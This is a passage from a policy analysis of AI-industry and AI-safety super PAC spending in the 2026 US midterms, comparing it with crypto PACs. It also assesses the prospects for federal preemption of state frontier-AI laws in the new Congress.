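Florida's 25th District was the only race on the list in which the two AI networks supported opposing candidates. Public First spent about three times as much on Singer as Think Big spent on Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, and Singer lost. (CNBC gave a higher figure for Think Big, $310,000.) Hashim overlooks this race in calling South Carolina the only competitive one that Leading the Future entered. The race was a small expense for the network, however, and Moskowitz was an incumbent in a very good year for Democrats, so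 the ads deserve little credit for his win.

Public First's success in Nebraska is no more informative. Ricketts was a sitting Republican senator, and Public First spent only $274,485 for him, while the crypto network Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*).

### The Democratic victory

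Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House, and that by some measures this was their best result since Watergate.

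A swing on that scale makes the effect of AI money hard to measure. Sataua's list of close races includes five Republicans supported by either network, and four of them lost. Republicans also lost close races where neither network had spent much. The candidates' party is a simpler explanation for these defeats than the source of their advertising.

Accounts of the election differ on how much AI contributed to the swing. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers influenced key races and helped Democrats win. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since an issue can help a party nationally without being the main reason for many votes.

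### The votes on data centers

Ballot measures give a clearer picture of opinion because voters decide one question instead of choosing between candidates with many positions. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. A day before Stan's report, Hashim wrote that more than 30 measures to restrict data centers had passed.

Data centers are most likely to end up on the ballot where residents are already fighting a project or expect one, so the places that held these votes were not a random sample of the country. Even so, only one of the 41 results favored the industry, and the national polls also found large majorities against data centers.

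The results were a particular setback for the Leading the Future network because it had started a public campaign for data centers two months earlier. Someone can vote against a data center because of its water use or effect on electricity bills and have no opinion on whether states should regulate frontier models, so the results don't show that voters wanted stricter rules for AI models or opposed a single federal standard. But a politician who supports the AI industry on either issue now has reason to fear being linked to the other, as Andrews linked Graham to data centers.

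The ballot measures also support part of Altman's argument, since the industry's money had not made data centers acceptable to the people asked to live near them. But the advertising campaign started at the end of August in only three states, so it had little time to change opinions and probably never reached many of the voters who decided the 41 measures.

### What the networks claimed afterward

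Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted by Stan. The loss in South Carolina supports that description, and the data center votes partly do. But it overstates how much the election was a contest over AI regulation. The network's Republican in Florida lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, and Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races.

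Hashim wrote that safety PACs "won big" while the industry's groups fell flat, which overstates Public First's record in those races. Public First may have done better in less competitive seats, but victories there would be little evidence of its influence, just as they are little evidence of Leading the Future's.

Public First's fall campaign is also harder to measure. AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker that Sataua cites. Subtracting the two networks' primary spending and Leading the Future's general election spending leaves about $18 million. That remainder includes both Public First's general election spending and smaller AI groups' spending over the whole cycle, so Public First could have spent either more or less than Leading the Future in the fall.

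Many of Leading the Future's candidates won in safe seats. According to White, the two industries' groups won every race in which their candidates were sure to win, but most of their spending on close races went to candidates who lost. White added that "you wouldn't know it from what the industries are saying". Some of the safe-seat winners may be grateful for the network's help in their primaries, but neither their victories nor the five close races provide evidence that its general election ads changed a result.

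## The AI and crypto super PACs compared in 2026

Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, also did badly in November, although it had about four times as much money. Fairshake and its allies started the year with roughly $193 million in cash, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed PACs and Trump's MAGA Inc. Enter 2026 With Huge War Chests*. Comparing the two networks helps separate problems specific to AI from those that any group supporting Republicans in close races would have had.

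| | Fairshake network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of 2026 | About $193 million | $49.6 million in its super PACs |
| Disclosed money raised | $204.3 million by June | $75.85 million by mid-October |
| Spent on federal races | $154.5 million | $37.6 million |
| Races | 93 | 50 |
| Average per race | $1.66 million | $0.75 million |
| Share spent in contests that were in doubt | 77 percent (all crypto super PACs) | 44 to 47 percent |
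| Main donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans |

Citation Needed's *Networks* is the source for Fairshake's fundraising total and donors. Its main donors include two large crypto companies, Coinbase and Ripple, which can treat political spending as a cost of doing business. Leading the Future has disclosed only one gift from a company that makes AI products, $100,000 from Perplexity. It received a third of its disclosed money from a married couple who have since stopped giving. Duong (2026) notes that the two networks also spent on a handful of the same races.

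Both networks spent about half their money supporting Republicans. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Fairshake spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Most of the rest went to opposing Dan Osborn, the independent Senate candidate in Nebraska. The crypto industry had spent about $10 million on each of two Democratic Senate candidates in 2024, but in 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), it spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election.

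The crypto super PACs have spent more in total mainly because they spent enormous sums on a few races. Their median spending per seat entered was $367,000, down from $817,000 in 2024, and they spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. The median for Think Big's 17 candidates was $638,280, based on Transformer's figures.

### Why a 92 percent win rate means little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so she and the spokesman must have counted one or two races differently.

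The overall win rate is a weighted average of 100 percent in the first group and 56 percent in the second, so it depends mostly on how many favorites the network supports. If Fairshake had also spent $150,000 in each of another 100 safe seats, or $15 million in total, its record would have risen to 184 wins in 192 races, or 96 percent, even though the extra spending would not have changed any results.

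A better baseline is each candidate's chance of winning before anyone spends money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives those odds for the 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, the nonprofit founded by Coinbase. Twenty-seven had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and another five had at least a 75 percent chance. At those minimum odds, the 32 candidates would be expected to win 28 races. If the other seven had an even chance, the whole group would be expected to win 31 or 32 of 39 races, or roughly 81 percent, without any help. Wins above that expected total would be a useful measure of influence.

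Win rates can still be useful publicity for the networks. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* observed that Leading the Future's early primary victories looked impressive to people who didn't follow Texas or North Carolina politics and served as a warning to other candidates.

Counting dollars instead of races gives less weight to small sums spent on safe seats. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates or causes that lost. But one expensive race can dominate this measure. According to White's breakdown, all crypto super PACs together spent about $87 million of $171 million on the losing side of a contest. Without the $64 million they spent on Ohio's Senate race, the losing share falls from 51 percent to 22 percent.

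### The same calculation for Leading the Future

Citation Needed lists 50 candidates on whom the network spent money. Four of those races are known to have gone against the network: Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his primary, and Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost in November. Counting Alex Bores's defeat as a success, the network got the result it wanted in at most 46 of 50 races, or 92 percent, the same rate Fairshake claims. The actual figure may be lower. Jay Feely, for example, ran in an Arizona district that White still listed as too close to call the morning after the election.

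The next table lists the contests that were reasonably in doubt, plus the two nominees who won their primaries with the network's help and then narrowly lost the general election.

| Candidate and contest | Millions of dollars | Did the network get the result it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Against Alex Bores, New York primary | 8.16 | Yes |
| Melissa Bean, Illinois primary | 1.14 | Yes |
| Julia Letlow, Louisiana runoff | 0.67 | Yes |
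| Jared Moskowitz, Florida general election | 0.31 | Yes |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | 4.80 | No |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois primary | 1.43 | No |
| Aaron Flint, Montana | 0.59 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | 0.51 | Won the primary, lost in November |

The network won four of the six contests it paid for. If the November defeats of Flint and Buckhout count as failures, it won four of eight, slightly worse than Fairshake's 10 of 18, though the sample is too small for the difference to be meaningful. Adding Chris Gober and Jim Kingston, who avoided runoffs in crowded open-seat primaries, would raise the four of eight to six of ten.

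The four failures cost $7.33 million, or 19 percent of the network's $37.6 million, which is close to crypto's 22 percent without Ohio. But the Bores campaign makes Leading the Future's close races look more successful than most of them were. Of the $17.6 million in the eight rows, 42 percent went to candidates who lost. Without Bores, that share rises to 78 percent.

The tracker lists spending for Darline Graham as $5.2 million rather than $4.8 million. The higher figure may include $374,286 that American Mission reported spending on Lindsey Graham in the same Senate race, according to Citation Needed. Using it would raise the share of all spending on the losing side to about 21 percent.

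The morning after the election, White counted nine losses in the 12 competitive races with a known winner. Leading the Future had paid for general election ads in only one of those nine races, in South Carolina. Most of the others involved crypto groups or Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative AI group. Headlines about crypto and AI losing together can therefore overstate Leading the Future's role in the losses.

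### The $64 million in Ohio

Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, ran again in 2026 for Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had left to become vice president. According to Grigera Naón, crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million against Brown. Brown won, although this was the most the industry had ever spent on one race.

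After Brown's 2024 defeat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the network.

Brown's win makes the threat less credible, but it doesn't prove that the ads were useless. His 2024 defeat was weak evidence of Fairshake's power because Trump carried Ohio easily that year. His 2026 victory is also weak evidence against that power, because Democrats were winning Senate races even in Kansas and South Carolina. A Democrat in a normal year might still fear $64 million in opposing ads.

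Crypto's failures in Democratic primaries are harder to attribute to the national mood. Crypto super PACs spent roughly $55 million opposing candidates, about $52 million of it against the five listed below.

| Crypto's target in 2026 | Spending against the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrod Brown (D), Ohio Senate | $24 million | Won |
| Dan Osborn (independent), Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million | Lost |
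| Juliana Stratton (D), Illinois Senate primary | $10.3 million | Won |
| La Shawn Ford (D), Illinois House primary | $2.5 million | Won |
| Oliver Gilbert (D), Florida House primary | $2.1 million | Won |

Stratton won her primary by nearly eight points. Fortune reported that Fairshake and its Democratic affiliate had also spent millions on her two main rivals. The closest crypto equivalent of Bores is Ford, a state legislator who had supported rules for the industry and ran for an open House seat. Ford won, but Bores narrowly lost. On this record, Leading the Future's one attack campaign did better than most of crypto's, although Bores lost to another co-sponsor of the same AI law.

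### What research finds about campaign advertising

Political scientists have found that campaigns persuade few people in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments that randomly assigned voters to receive campaign contact or not. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or home visits, so they are weaker evidence about television.

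Television advertising seems to have small effects. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of television market borders, where similar residents saw different amounts of presidential advertising. A typical difference in the two parties' advertising (one standard deviation) changed the vote margin by about half a percentage point. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) used a similar comparison for elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races below the presidency.

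Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, using ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point. Ads from outside groups worked about as well as the candidates' own.

The effects can also fade quickly. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw choose at random when and where to run about $2 million in early ads. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they report that a heavy week of television raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

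These studies suggest that Leading the Future was right to concentrate on primaries. Bores would have won if 2 percent of those who voted had switched to him from Micah Lasher, and late television ads could plausibly have an effect of that size. But his supporters outspent his opponents in the final weeks, and the experiments measure the effect of one campaign's ads, not what happens when two well-funded campaigns offset each other. In South Carolina, a similar share of voters would have had to switch to Graham, but party loyalty makes that much harder in November.

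*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016), a study of outside spending as a whole, found a larger effect. It compared states whose bans on corporate election spending ended after *Citizens United* with states that had no such bans. Ending the bans raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. This figure is not a change in vote share, and it includes every effect of the new spending, such as discouraging possible opponents from running.

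### How to test for fear

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) presents a formal model of influence through threats, in which an interest group offers to support a politician who cooperates and threatens to fund the opponent of one who doesn't. If the politician gives in, the group never has to carry out the threat, so its recorded spending understates its influence. The model also predicts that groups with narrow aims will give mostly to likely winners, a pattern Chamon and Kaplan found in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's spending fits that pattern, but a group that only wanted access to future members of Congress would also spend this way.

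Senators serve six-year terms, and only about a third face voters at any election. If the threat of attack ads drives their votes, those up for election soon should side with the industry more often than similar colleagues with years left. Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego voted for the stablecoin law in 2025, but neither is up for reelection until 2030. Agreement with the bill or gratitude for past help would explain their votes better than fear of ads in the next election.

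Researchers could make a similar comparison by counting the AI bills that state legislators sponsored before and after the campaign against Bores was announced in November 2025. If sponsorship fell only among legislators preparing to run for Congress, that would suggest the warning deterred them. Drafts and emails showing that a legislator abandoned a bill because of the super PAC would be stronger evidence, but few offices would release them voluntarily.

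An experiment could come closer to proof. Before the 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning that their reputations could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false claims. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that fact-checkers and other critics later questioned the accuracy of those legislators' statements less often. Researchers could similarly remind legislators of an industry's campaign fund and track their bills, but the reminders would themselves convey the industry's threat.

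Crypto's recent record in Congress suggests that fear of super PAC spending has only limited influence on lawmakers. The Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill on digital asset markets, in September 2026, even though Fairshake still had $146 million in June. Brown's later victory gave lawmakers another reason to doubt the threat.

### Did public attention make the method fail for AI?

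A common explanation for Leading the Future's poor results is that crypto's method works only when voters ignore the industry. Voters probably paid more attention to AI than to crypto. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress or governor. By some estimates, these ads were worth about $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. One of the new ads attacked Buckhout for benefiting from an AI super PAC. Campaigns usually test a message before spending heavily on it, so many of them must have expected this one to help. But Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and its count includes ads about billionaires and tax breaks as well as AI.

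In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 56 percent of voters called data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. Crypto got much less attention. In a CoinDesk survey cited by Citation Needed, 73 percent of voters disapproved of officials having business ties to crypto, but 55 percent didn't know the president had such ties.

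Public attention to AI doesn't explain why the crypto network also did badly. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections, and so did Leading the Future if Flint and Buckhout are counted. Both networks mainly supported Republicans in those races, so a Democratic wave would have hurt them whether or not voters cared about AI. The crypto network also lost several primaries that neither the wave nor AI obviously explains.

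The In These Times article, by two organizers from the advocacy group Make the Road Action, makes the case for a backlash partly by noting that about half the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. It doesn't compare them with similar incumbents who took no Palantir money, so the seats they held could explain the losses. A better test would compare Republicans backed by Leading the Future with other Republicans in similar seats, using the change in each party's vote since 2024.

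Attention to AI had a clearer effect on the money available to Leading the Future's opponents. Public First spent $13.1 million supporting Bores, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, more than the $509,000 Leading the Future had spent on her primary. Citation Needed's list of crypto networks includes no comparable group opposing the crypto industry.

Public attention could also make attack ads and outside support more damaging to the candidates they are meant to help. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky found that a candidate can benefit when an outside group attacks their opponent, largely because many voters don't connect the candidate with the ad. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews made that connection for voters with the nickname "Data Center Darline".

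Leading the Future helped create this attention. Axios wrote in June that the AI groups' spending had made the technology more visible to voters.

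## Congress after the election and the prospects for a federal AI law

Leading the Future wanted to elect a Congress that would override state AI laws. The Congress that takes office on January 3, 2027 is less likely to do so than the one it replaces. Democrats will control both chambers, and the Democrat behind the leading House bill now wants to keep stricter state laws in force.

### What each side can block

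The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills reach a vote, so Democrats can block a preemption bill by taking no action on it. Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate's 2025 moratorium, will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Republicans will also be unable to use the budget procedure they used for the moratorium, because it requires a majority.

Passing a law is much harder. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). They would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. An override would require at least 11 Republican senators. It would also require at least 29 House Republicans, even if Democrats hold the 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible.

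Trump's recent statements on AI regulation have been mixed. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Congress can still hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which a president can't veto. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to use both on AI companies.

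The administration can attack state laws without Congress, and Democrats can't easily stop it. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI both sued Colorado, but the state replaced its act before any court ruled, so the administration's legal theory remains largely untested. A bill to stop such lawsuits would need Trump's signature.

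Republicans keep both chambers until January 3, but a last attempt to preempt state AI laws would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats who refused before the election to override state laws without federal safeguards have even less reason to agree now, since they will soon be able to set the terms themselves. A preemption clause in the annual defense bill, which Republican leaders tried in 2025, would face the same obstacle.

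### The House bill and its new clause on state law

The June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. The other sponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

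The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

Those three areas are the core of the state frontier laws. According to the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill would displace. The essay also pointed out that the bill did not tie the preemption clause to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the ban on state rules could remain in force with no federal rules in their place.

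On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised version with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
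|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the states | No laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | No new substantive obligations on developers in the three areas | No rules weaker than the federal ones |
| Stricter state frontier laws | Displaced | Displaced | Kept |
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte and Trahan | Trahan |

Like the federal minimum wage, the revision would set a floor and let states require more. It would probably also fix the problem with the July version, because if the federal duties no longer applied, almost any state law would be more protective than what remained of the federal law.

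But someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the revised bill keeps the June draft's audit requirement, which New York's RAISE Act lacks, and its deadline for reporting incidents, which is longer than New York's. If courts compared the two laws clause by clause, New York's deadline would survive. If they compared the laws as a whole, the federal law might count as stronger, and New York could lose its deadline.

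The change to a federal floor removes most of what Leading the Future wanted from a federal law. Its leaders have asked for a "consistent" national framework, but a floor lets every state add to the federal rules. The loss might be smaller in practice, since a strong federal law would give states less reason to pass their own. But the law would not protect companies from new rules that a state might adopt in, say, 2029.

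The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Obernolte's support would still matter, because the bill needs Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A federal floor, which states could exceed with stricter laws, offers Republicans much less than the version he introduced in July.

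### What industry and safety groups would accept

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, is still arguing for a single set of rules. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. Little of that revenue could come from any version of the FRONTIER Act, which applies to a few large developers and leaves states free to regulate the businesses that use their models.

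Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group led by Public First's Brad Carson, would accept preemption under strict conditions. ARI says a federal bill that falls short of its minimum standards "must not preempt any state law regulating frontier AI". A bill that meets them could displace state rules only on the specific tasks Congress gives the federal government, such as testing models for catastrophic risks or accrediting evaluators. ARI also wants people to keep their right to sue under state law and opposes giving companies immunity because they followed the federal rules.

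On one point, Carson's group is more open to preemption than Trahan's revision is. The group would let federal safeguards replace state frontier rules, including stricter ones, if the safeguards were strong enough. That leaves room for a bargain in which the industry accepts strict federal duties and states are barred from setting stricter rules on a few subjects. The network has never said publicly how much regulation it would accept in return for that limit on the states.

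### The Senate leadership contest

AI became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer. In a November 19 letter to both senators, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a "day-one plan" to support independent evaluation of AI models, reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and hold companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. The letter does not mention state laws or preemption.

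Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan one in September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. He answered Hickenlooper in his own letter, promising to bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. His list includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for the harm their products cause. Both measures go beyond the disclosure rules that most state frontier laws rely on.

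A new committee would not necessarily write the law on preemption, because select and joint committees usually investigate and hold hearings while standing committees draft the bills. A special committee could bring more attention to AI, as Hickenlooper hopes, but senators could also cite it as evidence of progress while the standing committees disagree.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that how the Senate works matters as much as who leads it. They object to the private meetings on AI that Schumer organized in 2023, when he was majority leader. Their argument also applies to the super PACs, because donors who hope to gain access to lawmakers benefit most when lawmakers write the rules in private.

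### The networks' allies in the new Congress

Party leaders assign committee seats at the start of each Congress, so the new lists are not final. In the old Congress, the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, included three House members whom Leading the Future supported: Obernolte and the Democrats Yvette Clarke and Rob Menendez. Trahan also sat on the committee.

The three might not vote together on state laws. Obernolte wrote the preemption clause, while Clarke has long wanted companies to assess the harms of automated decisions. The network also endorsed Subramanyam, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

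Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future endorsed, and Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI with Ted Lieu. The commission criticized the June draft, so endorsing Gottheimer evidently did not win Leading the Future a favorable reception for the kind of bill it wanted.

The election also left the network's Republican winners with less influence. American Mission spent much of its money on open seats, so many of its successful House candidates will be first-term members of the minority, with little say over which AI bills the House considers. Their votes could still help sustain a veto, so they will be more useful to the network for stopping a strict law than for passing the one it wanted.

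### Competing forecasts

Hashim wrote in Transformer the morning after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Democrats' statements since then support the claim that legislation is more likely. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly.

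Public opinion also favors action. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI and that 74 percent don't trust the leaders of AI companies. But people who want guardrails can still disagree about what a bill should include. The same article reports that Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than anything in the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will have to settle such differences among themselves before they can negotiate with Republicans.

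By contrast, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that because any bill has to survive the veto, Congress has a chance to pass a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

A veto can stop a strict law, but it can't make Democrats vote for a lenient one. If negotiations fail, the state frontier laws stay in place. Many Democrats could accept that result, but the companies that want one national standard could not. The threat of a veto therefore gives the industry less bargaining power on preemption than Londono suggests. It gives the industry more on subjects that no state has regulated, such as recursive self-improvement, because failed negotiations would leave no rules.

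Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect state AI laws to keep multiplying whatever Congress does. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in Lawfare on December 7, 2026, they write that the midterms "won't end America's AI patchwork" but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A patchwork of state laws can coexist with a federal standard, especially if the standard sets a minimum that states may exceed.

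The forecast about the states is the safest of these because it doesn't depend on agreement in Washington. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it.

A federal law on frontier models is plausible before the 2028 election. Obernolte and Trahan have already agreed once on the main duties it would impose, and Trump has often asked for a single standard. The clause on state law is the hardest part. Barring states from setting stricter rules could lose the Democrats needed to pass the bill, but allowing stricter rules would give Trump little of the uniformity he asked for.

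### The network's next steps

Leading the Future does not appear to have published a plan for the 2028 elections or changed its demands since November. Stan reports that it had about $20 million left, which would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Alex Bores. Build American AI had more than twice that in August and may be more useful in 2027, because it can lobby state legislatures on data centers as well as Congress on preemption.

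The network will soon have to take a position on Trahan's revision. It could oppose a national framework because stricter state laws would survive, or accept one without the uniformity it has campaigned for since 2025. It accepted safety duties for developers when it supported the final RAISE Act, but it has given no sign that it would accept a federal law that lets each state add further duties.
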